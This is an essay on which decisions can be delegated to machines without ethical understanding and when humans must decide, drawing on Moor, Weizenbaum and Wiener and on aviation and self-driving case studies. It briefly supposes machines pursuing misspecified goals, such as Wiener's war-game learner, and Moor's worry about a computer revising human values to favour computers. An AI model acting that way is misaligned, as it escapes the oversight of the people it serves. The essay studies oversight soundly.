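# Which decisions can be left to machines that do not understand their ethical consequences, and when a human must decide

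## The question and the arguments behind it

Delegating a decision to a machine means giving it the authority to settle a matter, not only to advise on it. People have long done this with thermostats. In ordinary speech, a thermostat decides when the boiler comes on, and nobody minds that it doesn't know what cold feels like. But when a parole board decides whether to release a prisoner, people expect its members to understand what a year of liberty is worth and what a new victim would suffer. Many decisions that machines now make or could make fall between these two, including decisions about loans, benefits, medicines and the paths of aircraft.

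For many decisions, a machine can produce the same output as a thoughtful person would. The philosopher Martin Peterson accepts this in an article from Texas A&M University (2025), but denies that an AI system can be a moral agent. Such a machine lacks ethical understanding, a grasp of why a consequence matters morally. For which decisions does this lack of understanding matter?

The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, supplied many of the distinctions people still use to answer this question. Deciding in the narrow sense means arriving at a course of action by any method. Someone who flips a coin or picks a card during a card trick has decided in this sense, and it is the only sense in which a thermostat decides. Deciding in the broad sense also includes finding out which courses are open, weighing them, and choosing on that basis, as a parole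 board should.

Moor argued that computers can make decisions in the broad sense, in reply to the objection that they only flip elaborate coins. His example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula whose terms stood for features of the board. Over many games, some against itself, the program changed the features and their weights until it beat a human champion. It could not have done this by following every path through the game, which Samuel estimated would take 10²¹ centuries. Moor saw no reason to require that the decider be conscious of deciding, since drivers in heavy traffic make complicated decisions while thinking about something else.

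He also distinguished the ability to decide from the power to decide. Many people may have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only one has the power, which comes from an election. Similarly, an institution can quickly give a machine the power to decide on a loan or a dose, whether or not the machine has the ability.

### Where the person stands

Engineers and lawyers distinguish degrees of delegation by how much control a person has over the machine's cycle of sensing, choosing and acting, which they call the loop. With a human in the loop, the machine's output takes effect only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts by itself and nobody can intervene before its action takes effect.

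These labels describe a person's formal role, but that person may do very little in practice. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it does not flag, despite other available evidence. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among those with more experience. A reviewer who accepts an output because a machine produced it adds no independent check, so the EDPS wants organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it were acting alone.

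CNIL, the French data protection authority, describes the opposite habit in *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024). It calls this aversion bias, in which people reject a system's suggestions on principle, and warns that either habit can make results worse than the machine's own. So it is not enough to ask whether there is a human in the loop. Wagner and colleagues (2025) ask what options, data and time the person has, and what liability attaches to the choice.

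### Two early warnings

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, doubted that human supervision of machines would offer much protection. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that people cannot assume they will be able to correct a machine just because they made it. Machines that learn do things their designers did not foresee, and checkers programs at the time could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Designers may be able to work out why a machine acted as it did, but it may have finished by then, much as a car may hit a wall before the driver reacts.

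An off switch does not solve this, because someone has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the supervisor to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand up because he gets no feedback from them about where his limbs are. He concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they "really desire".

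Wiener gave two examples of a purpose that falls short of this. One is a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. It cannot learn from real nuclear wars, so it has to train on war games. If the scoring of the game differs from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the expense of the country's survival. The other is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. I think the factory would be the more instructive example, except that nothing in it happens fast.

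The bottles pile up for half a year in a warehouse that anyone could walk into, but the information doesn't reach the one man who could stop the line. Speed is the most common reason for a supervisor to be late, but this example shows that a supervisor can also be late when the process is slow.

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that parodied a psychotherapist by turning the user's own phrases into questions. David Berry's *The Limits of Computation* recounts how startled Weizenbaum was by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum conceded that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, but held that nobody ought to give them such tasks. His objection did not depend on lateness or error. Even the computers' "correct" answers would rest "on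 bases no human being should be willing to accept", in a passage that Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024) reproduces. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of the book, explains that deciding is computation, which can ultimately be programmed, while choosing comes from judgment, which takes in emotion and other things that cannot be quantified. By that standard, Samuel's program made no choices, because it weighed positions by computation.

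In *A Response to John McCarthy*, a reply to the AI pioneer's hostile review, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he saw no way to put a limit on a computer's intelligence. He argued that a computer comes to know the world differently from a human being, so its intelligence must stay alien to a certain range of human affairs. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that a patient whose therapist is a computer would learn to regard himself as an object.

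The passage in the book makes two claims, one much stronger than the other. The stronger claim, which Moor argued against, is that a machine's bases for its decisions are "always and necessarily" unacceptable. The weaker is that, since nobody *now* knows how to make computers wise, nobody ought *now* to give them tasks that demand wisdom.

### Moor's reply: competence is something to test

Moor argued that how well a computer performs a given intellectual task is an empirical question, on which people can gather evidence. This put him at odds with both the optimists Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who predicted in 1958 that machines would handle the full range of problems that human minds do, and the critic Hubert Dreyfus, who thought further significant progress extremely unlikely. Logic does set some limits, since no program can determine for every possible program whether it will ever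 halt, but people cannot do that either, and the relevant comparison is with people. As an example of what testing can show, Moor cited DENDRAL, a program that matched the best chemists at identifying molecules from certain families but performed at a novice's level or worse in most other areas of chemistry. He thought the computers of 1979 were nowhere near the general intelligence of an average person. Although that assessment is long out of date, his method does not depend on it.

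The evidence needed to judge a decision-maker's competence depends on the kind of decision. Under clear standards, an observer can classify every decision, or series of decisions, as correct or incorrect. Betting on horses is an example, because the horse either wins or does not. After enough bets, the bettor has a record of right and wrong decisions, and if the record is good, it hardly matters that he cannot explain his choices. Under fuzzy standards, at least some decisions are hard to classify this way. Nobody can count a professor's "correct" grades, but one can ask the professor to justify each grade and judge competence from the reasons given. Most decisions fall between these extremes. Reasons also matter under clear standards when the record is missing or nobody trusts it.

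Moor thought computers could pass the fuzzy kind of test as well. MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on antibiotics, had more than 200 rules and could explain how it reached a conclusion. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable. This is a limited track record, since it measures agreement with experts who, as Moor noted, disagreed among themselves about some therapies.

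This part of the test has held up least well. MYCIN's explanations listed the rules that had produced its advice. A language model generates its justification the same way it generates any other text, so a well-phrased reason may have little to do with what produced the answer. Sparrow (2025) goes further in *The Testimony Gap*, arguing that reasons from a machine can justify a belief or an action only where some person accepts responsibility for them. Moor would probably have replied that a good argument is good whoever makes it. That is surely right for a proof, but less obviously right for a judge's sentence, where the reasons are partly someone's commitment to stand behind the result.

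Moor argued against Weizenbaum that being an outsider means lacking information, not competence. A foreign physician may be the best judge of illness in a society whose customs he does not share, and a computer may be very good at treating infections even though it never catches them. Moor also found the word "bases" ambiguous. If it means the machine's internal workings, these need not resemble a person's to be reliable. If it means the reasons the machine can give, a computer might conceivably offer detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. This may never happen, but Weizenbaum had not shown that it is impossible.

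This argument succeeds against the claim of "always and necessarily", but it does not refute the weaker claim. An empiricist has no reason to reject the weaker claim, because if wisdom is an ability, someone should demonstrate it before anyone relies on it. The argument also does not address the worry about psychotherapy, which concerns what the arrangement does to the patient, however competent the therapist is.

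Moor's own procedure allows for that worry. He wanted people to ask two questions whenever a computer makes decisions. The first is what the nature of its competence is and how anyone has demonstrated it. The second is why, given our basic goals and values, it is better to use a computer than a person. The first question can show that a person made the decision. Moor imagined a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when all it did was list the 20% of employees with the least seniority. The computer was competent at sorting a list, but a manager decided on the layoff and chose seniority as the criterion, then attributed the decision to the computer.

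### Three rules he rejected and one he kept

Moor tried out three simple rules before settling on his own.

- *Computers should never make decisions that humans want to make.* A computer that chose which shoe a person puts on first would be a pointless intrusion. But if a computer's diagnoses and treatments saved many more lives than physicians' did, the pleasure of deciding would be a weak reason to refuse it.
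- *Computers should never make decisions that humans make more competently.* Some work is so dull or dangerous, such as certain factory jobs or long space flights, that sparing people from it may be worth some loss of competence.
- *Computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override,* that is, set aside. Moor asked his readers to suppose that driverless cars cut deaths sharply and that accidents soar whenever people take over. There would then be a persuasive case for removing the override.

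In all three counterexamples, Moor treats the choice of decision maker as a means and asks which decision maker would produce better consequences. A reader who thinks that people have a right to settle certain matters themselves, well or badly, will not find the medical example decisive. Even if a computer knows better than any physician which treatment works, the patient may still be entitled to decline it. The driverless car is also a stipulated case, so it shows only that the third rule could fail.

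Moor kept only one prohibition, that computers should never decide our basic goals and values or the priorities among them. His examples included human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth. People judge every other decision by these values and, by definition, have no further standard for judging the values themselves. A computer that changed them might promote the welfare of computers at human expense, and people could not detect this by testing its competence. Moor thought people would lose little from the ban, because they rarely revise their basic values.

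Deborah Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replies that nobody can keep to this ban, because values are by their nature bound up with the decisions computers make. The work of another philosopher, Gabbrielle Johnson, helps show how this happens. As the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *Review of "Algorithmic bias"* summarises it, developers make value judgments when they choose a program's goal, its criteria for success, and what counts as a mistake.

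A small calculation makes the point concrete. Suppose a program estimates the probability *p* that an applicant will default on a loan. The lender gains *G* if the applicant repays and loses *L* if not. Refusing someone who would have repaid also does that person some harm, *H*. Lending is then the better choice when (1 − *p*)(*G* + *H*) is greater than *pL*, which means when

*p* < (*G* + *H*) / (*G* + *H* + *L*).

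Suppose *L* is nine times *G*. If the lender counts the applicant's harm as nothing, the cutoff is 10%. If it counts that harm as twice *G*, the cutoff rises to 25%. Whether applicants between 10% and 25% get a loan therefore depends on *H*. The program's estimates are equally accurate either way, so nobody can tell from its past predictions which cutoff is right. Leaving *H* out of the formula is the same as setting it to zero.

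Moor can answer that a person picked the number and so set the priority. That holds if someone did pick it, knowing what it stood for, but often a developer accepts a default setting and nobody thinks about the harm to the applicant. Some makers now also deliberately leave the weighing to the machine. Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude, as quoted by the Prindle Institute, which publishes on applied ethics, favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules". People still choose the values there, but the model settles their priority in each new situation. Moor's rule still has some use despite Johnson's objection, but people cannot apply it by sorting decisions into those that involve values and those that don't. Somebody has to find the weights inside a decision and take responsibility for them.

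### A test case: "suspicious"

The philosopher of technology Scott Robbins (2020), in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, would restrict machines to descriptive outputs, such as "man", "black bag" or "inside", and leave evaluative ones to people. Thin evaluative terms, such as "bad", express little more than a verdict, while thick ones, such as "suspicious", combine a verdict with a description. Calling someone "suspicious" might mean that he is alone, wearing a ski mask, loitering and biting his fingernails, and that this is bad. Robbins thinks a camera system should report "loitering" and "solitary", and a human should decide whether the man is suspicious.

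The harm Robbins has in mind is real. Labelling a person "suspicious" can bring the police, and it tells him that he is unwanted in the neighbourhood. If the only ground for the label was that he was black, whoever applied it should answer for that. When an opaque system applies it, nobody can see which facts led to it, so people lose control over what the word means in practice. In *What machines shouldn't do* (2025), Robbins adds that nobody can say how effective an evaluative machine is. This is true of "suspicious", because no later event shows that a person was suspicious, the way a race result shows which horse won. Arrests can't settle it, because they depend on whom the police stopped, and the police stopped the people the system flagged.

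His replacement labels still involve judgment, however. To loiter is to hang about without an apparent good reason, and deciding what counts as a good reason means judging the person standing there. A strictly descriptive output would be something like "has stood within ten metres of this door for 20 minutes", though someone still had to choose to report standing still and to set the threshold at 20 minutes rather than five. A guard who gets an alert with the words "loitering, solitary" has almost been told what to think, and automation bias may lead the guard to accept that judgment.

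So the line between description and evaluation is a matter of degree, and Johnson's point about hidden weights applies to both. The distinction is still useful to designers because it prompts them to ask what would show an output to be wrong. Robbins (2021) also states the restriction more narrowly in *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, which is concerned with evaluative outputs that have morally significant consequences, such as surveilling, detaining or shooting someone. That version lets a program call a film good, which the broader one, read literally, does not.

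### What understanding could add

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2015) argued in *The Singularity* that if a diagnostic system proves better than human experts, using its results becomes morally obligatory, whether or not it can think. But he was alarmed by the prospect of "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". Each step toward that makes sense on its own, as using a calculator does. But people habitually credit such systems with more understanding than they have, as ELIZA's users did, and so ask them to do things they were never designed to do. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take over again. Better machines do not remove this danger, because the authority people hand over can grow as fast as the machines' competence, or faster.

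Even if performance is what counts, understanding might contribute to it by helping a decision-maker notice cases that nobody foresaw. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over control when it meets something unusual. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may carry on if its designers gave it no mechanism for deferral, which means passing a case to a person. In the EDPS's example of what should happen, a welfare system alerts an official when an applicant's hardship appears in no document. Someone who knows what benefits are for can see that the form has missed something. A machine without that knowledge needs either a designer who anticipated the gap or a general ability to detect such gaps, which testers have checked on cases unlike those it learned from.

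A person who understands a rule's consequences may also see that it has a cruel result even when applied correctly. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades using each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students suffered disproportionately. Moor used grading as an example of a fuzzy standard, and applying his test reveals the fault, since earlier pupils' bad results are a poor reason to mark down a particular girl at the same school this year. Any teacher could have pointed this out, but the people who understood the problem had no power to act on it. The EDPS notes that the regulator's external advisory group could not alter how the algorithm was applied.

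Both of these are abilities, and Moor could fairly say that machines might acquire them and that people can test for them. Answering for a decision is different. In *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, a competition essay, Lina Alrawashdeh (2023) argues that a computer cannot properly be blamed, because blame presupposes a grasp of moral reasons. In her view, saying that a computer wronged someone makes as little sense as saying that a heart attack did. She would therefore reserve for people the "original" decisions, which set the rules, and let computers make "derivative" ones, which apply rules that someone else has made and will answer for.

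Alrawashdeh's own example shows how much depends on that distinction. A nurse follows hospital guidelines and gives a young woman with chest pain low priority, and the woman has a heart attack while she waits. Alrawashdeh holds that if the guidelines were at fault, the people who wrote them are responsible and the nurse is not. That account would still hold if a computer took the nurse's place. But a nurse who saw the woman turn grey could fetch a doctor, and most people would blame a nurse who did not. By her classification, judges also make derivative decisions, which would open to computers the work that Weizenbaum wanted to keep from them.

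The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023) reproduces a slide from an IBM presentation, given in the same year as Moor's essay, with the rule that a computer must never make a management decision because it "can never be held accountable". That reason is not enough to justify the rule, because the people who delegated the decision may be able to answer for it. They can fairly be held accountable if they knew roughly what the machine would do and could have prevented it. Otherwise, the result is what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody seems fairly answerable because a machine made the decision. Moor thought that people have a duty to keep asking his two questions after they delegate a decision, and he expected economic pressure to stop them from asking.

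## Aircraft collision avoidance: when pilots must obey the machine

When the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) orders a climb or descent, international rules require airline pilots to obey, even if an air traffic controller has told them to do the opposite. The United States requires TCAS on airliners with more than 30 seats. Pilots are formally in the loop because they must move the controls, but in practice the rule delegates the decision to a machine that, unlike them, does not understand what a mid-air collision would mean.

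### How TCAS chooses

TCAS works independently of the controllers' radar. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and calculates their distance and altitude from the replies. The 2011 guide to the system from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains that alerts depend mainly on time, not distance:

time to closest approach (seconds) = range (nautical miles) ÷ closing speed (knots) × 3,600

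Two aircraft 4 nautical miles apart and closing at 480 knots are 4 ÷ 480 × 3,600 = 30 seconds from their closest approach. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory (a warning to look for the other aircraft) at 48 seconds and a resolution advisory (an instruction to manoeuvre) at 35, so the pilots would already have their instruction. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, the thresholds are 40 and 25 seconds, so they would have only the warning. TCAS issues either alert only if the two aircraft are also close in altitude, or about to be. Longer thresholds give more protection but also more needless alerts, and the designers had to balance the two.

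The formula works poorly when aircraft close slowly. An aircraft one nautical mile away and closing at 60 knots is dangerously near, but it would not trigger an alert because it is still a minute away. The designers therefore added a minimum distance within which the range test counts as met at any closing speed. For instructions at cruising altitude, this distance is 1.1 nautical miles.

To select a direction, TCAS models a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot reacts within five seconds and reaches 1,500 feet per minute. It selects the direction that gives more vertical separation, unless that means crossing the other aircraft's altitude and the other direction gives enough separation. If both aircraft have TCAS, the first unit to detect the threat selects a direction and sends a message that restricts the other to the opposite one. Occasionally both units select the same direction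 at once, and the aircraft with the higher transponder address then reverses its selection.

The designers could use something as arbitrary as a transponder address to decide which aircraft climbs and which descends, because the two only need to go different ways.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots and a Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people aboard were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, his colleague had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had removed the visual conflict warning from the controller's radar screen, and nobody had told him. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus from a second workstation. A controller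 in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by telephone.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory in both cockpits. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders the Boeing down and the Tupolev up. The Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down, as the controller asked. |
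| 21:34:58 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and starts to descend. |
| 21:34:59 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says "climb". The instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it. |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their "TCAS descent" by radio. The controller does not notice the message. |
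| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot objects again. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft die. |

The copilot who objected had no official function on that flight, and nobody in the cockpit said that TCAS had priority over the controller. The Tupolev's operations manual gave the controller the highest priority. According to Flight International, Russian regulations and the TCAS manufacturer's guidance also ranked controllers above the device. So the Tupolev's crew were following the rule they had, which differed from the Boeing crew's.

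Either rule might have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed more than 1,000 feet below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The aircraft would also have missed each other if the Tupolev had climbed when the Boeing descended. The accident is therefore strong evidence that pilots in this situation need a single authority, and that everyone has to know which one it is, but only weak evidence that machines judge better than controllers.

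There were good reasons to choose TCAS over the controller. The two units exchange messages every second, while the controller could not see what TCAS had told either crew. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was at 2 o'clock, to their right, when Flight International puts it at roughly 10 o'clock, to their left. TCAS gives an instruction only when the ordinary system of separation has failed or is about to fail, which is a bad time to rely on that system.

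### The rule and its exceptions

Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, require pilots to "obey and follow" TCAS instructions regardless of what the controller says. The only exception would be when obeying was too dangerous. In its procedures, ICAO now tells pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with one from air traffic control. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on a website for pilots, says that crews trained on TCAS in the United States were already doing this. Under US rules, once a crew reports that it is responding to TCAS, the controller must not issue contrary instructions.

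In a further recommendation of May 2004, the BFU distinguished between declining an instruction and reversing it. A pilot told to climb may decline if climbing would endanger the aircraft, but must never descend instead. The other aircraft's descent still helps if the pilot stays level, but descending too may cancel it out. Moor rejected the rule that computers should never make decisions people cannot override. In collision avoidance, pilots can easily override the machine but are mostly forbidden to, because one pilot's override can kill the people in another aircraft.

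The exceptions cover hazards that TCAS cannot detect. It has no information about aircraft without a working transponder, and its instructions may direct an aircraft toward rising terrain. The FAA adds an exception for crews who can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. This exception is risky, since the FAA also describes crews who watched the wrong aircraft or lost sight of the right one.

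TCAS does not need to understand why a collision is bad, because its designers did and fixed its purpose in advance. They also had an easier moral problem than most. One aircraft at Überlingen carried two people and the other 69, but TCAS did not need those numbers, because the same pair of manoeuvres would have protected everyone.

The designers made one choice that someone might reasonably dispute. Their safety studies predicted that TCAS would cause some near-collisions but cut the total to less than a tenth of what it would otherwise be. They accepted that trade-off even though the people TCAS endangers may not be the people it saves. Most passengers would presumably accept it too, since none of them can know beforehand which group they will be in, but it is still a moral judgment, and people made it before any aircraft took off.

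### What obedience costs

A habit of obeying machines can also make people worse at noticing when the machine is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?*. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, details what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students flew eight short flights, tracking a target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this half that the aid could fail but the gauges and other instruments were always accurate.

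Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The results on those events were poor:

- **Unannounced events.** Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 out of six, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%.
- **Wrong instructions.** Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 out of six, or 65%, although the instruments contradicted the aid. Almost a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

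The students who used the aid guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time on each measure. They followed it despite underestimating it, so excessive faith in the aid does not explain this very well.

The aid still did more good than harm. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those who did not. On the 88 events where the aid worked, it raised the share of correct responses by about 13 percentage points. On the 12 where it failed, it lowered the share by about 52 points. If people trusted it just as much when it failed more often, its harm would outweigh its benefit once it failed on more than roughly one event in five. That calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but an airline would not.

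Automation bias affects airline crews as well as students at a desktop computer. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in simulated flights with automated cockpits, and found that some falsely remembered seeing cues they had expected to see. Pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. The experimenters' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, though, so the finding may only show that careful pilots feel accountable. The same bias appears in accounts of how Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

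These results do not undermine the TCAS rule, because the students had time to check instruments they knew were always right. The Tupolev's crew had only 36 seconds, in the dark, with a wrong bearing from the controller, and their navigator thought the other aircraft would pass beneath them. Obedience makes sense when a person's own check is less reliable than the machine in the time available. A pilot who obeys a fuel display in the same way, despite having an hour to spare and a second gauge beside it, skips a check that would have worked.

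### A machine that takes the controls

Hard turns in a fighter jet can drain blood from the pilot's brain, and a pilot who loses consciousness cannot respond to a warning. The US Air Force Research Laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to collisions with the ground. To prevent these collisions, it worked with Lockheed Martin and NASA to develop the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which flies the aircraft itself.

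The system predicts the jet's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article for the Air Force's *Airman* magazine, the system first prompts the pilot to act when a crash is imminent. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity, and then hands back control. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* mentions an override, so in the terms used for delegation the pilot is on the loop, though an unconscious pilot cannot use the override and is therefore out of the loop.

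Shapiro lists three requirements, in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not lose control of the aircraft, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must let the pilot fly low, fight and hold close formation, and act only when it has to.
3. **Prevent collisions.**

Preventing collisions is the system's purpose but ranks last among its requirements, even though a system that never did anything would satisfy the first two. The order matters when the requirements conflict. A system that put preventing collisions first would pull up early and keep interrupting pilots who were flying low on purpose. Auto GCAS waits until the last instant, accepting a smaller safety margin to avoid interfering with the pilot. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that it can prevent 98% of ground collisions. The ranking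 is an ethical decision about how much a pilot's freedom to carry out the mission is worth against that pilot's safety, and the designers made it in an office, where they had time to argue about it.

In one case Shapiro describes, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The jet then levelled itself and climbed. The instructor could not tell whether the student or the machine had done it, and only the cockpit recording settled it. Even with clear standards, crediting a machine with a rescue requires working out what would have happened without it.

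Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, the highest published count. AFRL's page lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count is dated, so the current total may be higher. Testers had earlier recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will fit the system to two jet types, and Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) reported on 2 December that Lockheed Martin will supply such a system for Israel's F-16s.

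Delaying the system also put pilots at risk. Shapiro writes that it was fully functional in the early 1990s, but that the Air Force halted the programme because of accident data. When Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed those data in 2003, he found that they did not account for hours flown. Once he included the hours, it became clear that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too slowly or were incapacitated. Pilots flew without the system for about two decades, partly because of a badly calculated accident rate.

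### MCAS: authority on one sensor's word

Boeing's 737 MAX also had a system that could move the controls by itself, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people, 189 on Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018 and 157 on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which affected its handling when the nose was high. MCAS compensated by adjusting the trim of the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on measurements of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two sensors for this, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

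Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, found in their 2019 final report that a replacement sensor on the Lion Air jet read 21 degrees too high, which caused MCAS to push the nose down needlessly. Each activation could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. Pilots could stop it with the trim switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switches. The crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. The day before, another crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft. They cut power to the tail trim and landed safely, with a third pilot in the cockpit to help.

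Boeing had assumed that any crew would recognise the problem and deal with it promptly. In a 2019 report on how Boeing had assessed the system's safety, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explained that Boeing's simulator tests had not properly checked this assumption, because they reproduced the unwanted movement of the tail but not the sensor failure that would cause it. The test pilots therefore never had to deal with a control column shaking to warn of a stall and alerts about airspeed and altitude all at once, as the Lion Air crew did. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the flight manual, so the Lion Air crew could not have read about it there.

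After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to cut the power to the trim if this happened. The Ethiopian crew did so, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS and the false sensor readings that triggered it. The NTSB agreed about MCAS but argued that the crew's handling of thrust and trim had also contributed. Even if the NTSB is right, a design that is safe only when a startled crew responds well should be backed by evidence that startled crews respond well.

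### What separates TCAS from MCAS

Auto GCAS takes control by itself, as MCAS did, and has a good record, so the main difference between MCAS and TCAS cannot be that TCAS does not take control. TCAS is also vulnerable to wrong data, because it relies on the altitude that the other aircraft reports.

The consequences of a false alarm differ far more. A needless TCAS instruction typically moves an airliner a few hundred feet up or down, and a needless Auto GCAS recovery takes the jet away from the ground. Needless activations of MCAS repeatedly pushed an airliner towards the ground soon after take-off. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* cites advice that full automation often suits rigid tasks with a low probability of system failure. That advice omits the consequences of a failure, which matter as much as its probability. If the designers of MCAS had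 put "do no harm" first, they would have had to ask what it would do with a broken sensor.

TCAS also depends on pilots responding as its designers expect, and the designers tested that expectation. In 1982 Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours with the displays hidden from the pilots, to see what alerts it would have given. In 1987 it flew an improved version for about 1,200 hours with pilots free to respond, and collected questionnaires after each alert. Continued monitoring once the system was in general use showed that some pilots who heard "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" sped up their climb or descent when they should have slowed it, so the designers changed the words to "Level off, level off". After Überlingen and an earlier near-collision in Japan, they also changed the logic so that TCAS can reverse its instructions when one pilot goes the wrong way.

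Even with only the faulty sensor to go by, a person turning the Lion Air jet's trim wheel would have seen the sea getting closer and stopped. MCAS had no such check. When designers leave a decision to a machine that doesn't understand it, they have to build in checks for whatever a person would have noticed, at least where missing it could be fatal. Boeing's revised MCAS, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column.

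## Self-driving cars: a human backup compared with none

When Uber tested self-driving cars on public roads, it kept a human on the loop. An employee sat in the driver's seat, watched the road and was supposed to brake if the software made a mistake. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, carries passengers with nobody in that seat. Comparing the two gives only a rough idea of how much a human backup helps, because Uber's software was an early prototype and Waymo's has had years more development.

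### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m. when an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, hit her at 39 mph and killed her. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software had classified her up to that point:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
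|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
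| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never correctly predicted her path. It predicted an object's path from the object's class and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the class changed. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept reclassifying her, so it treated her as a series of new objects, several of them stationary. The designers also hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered such people.

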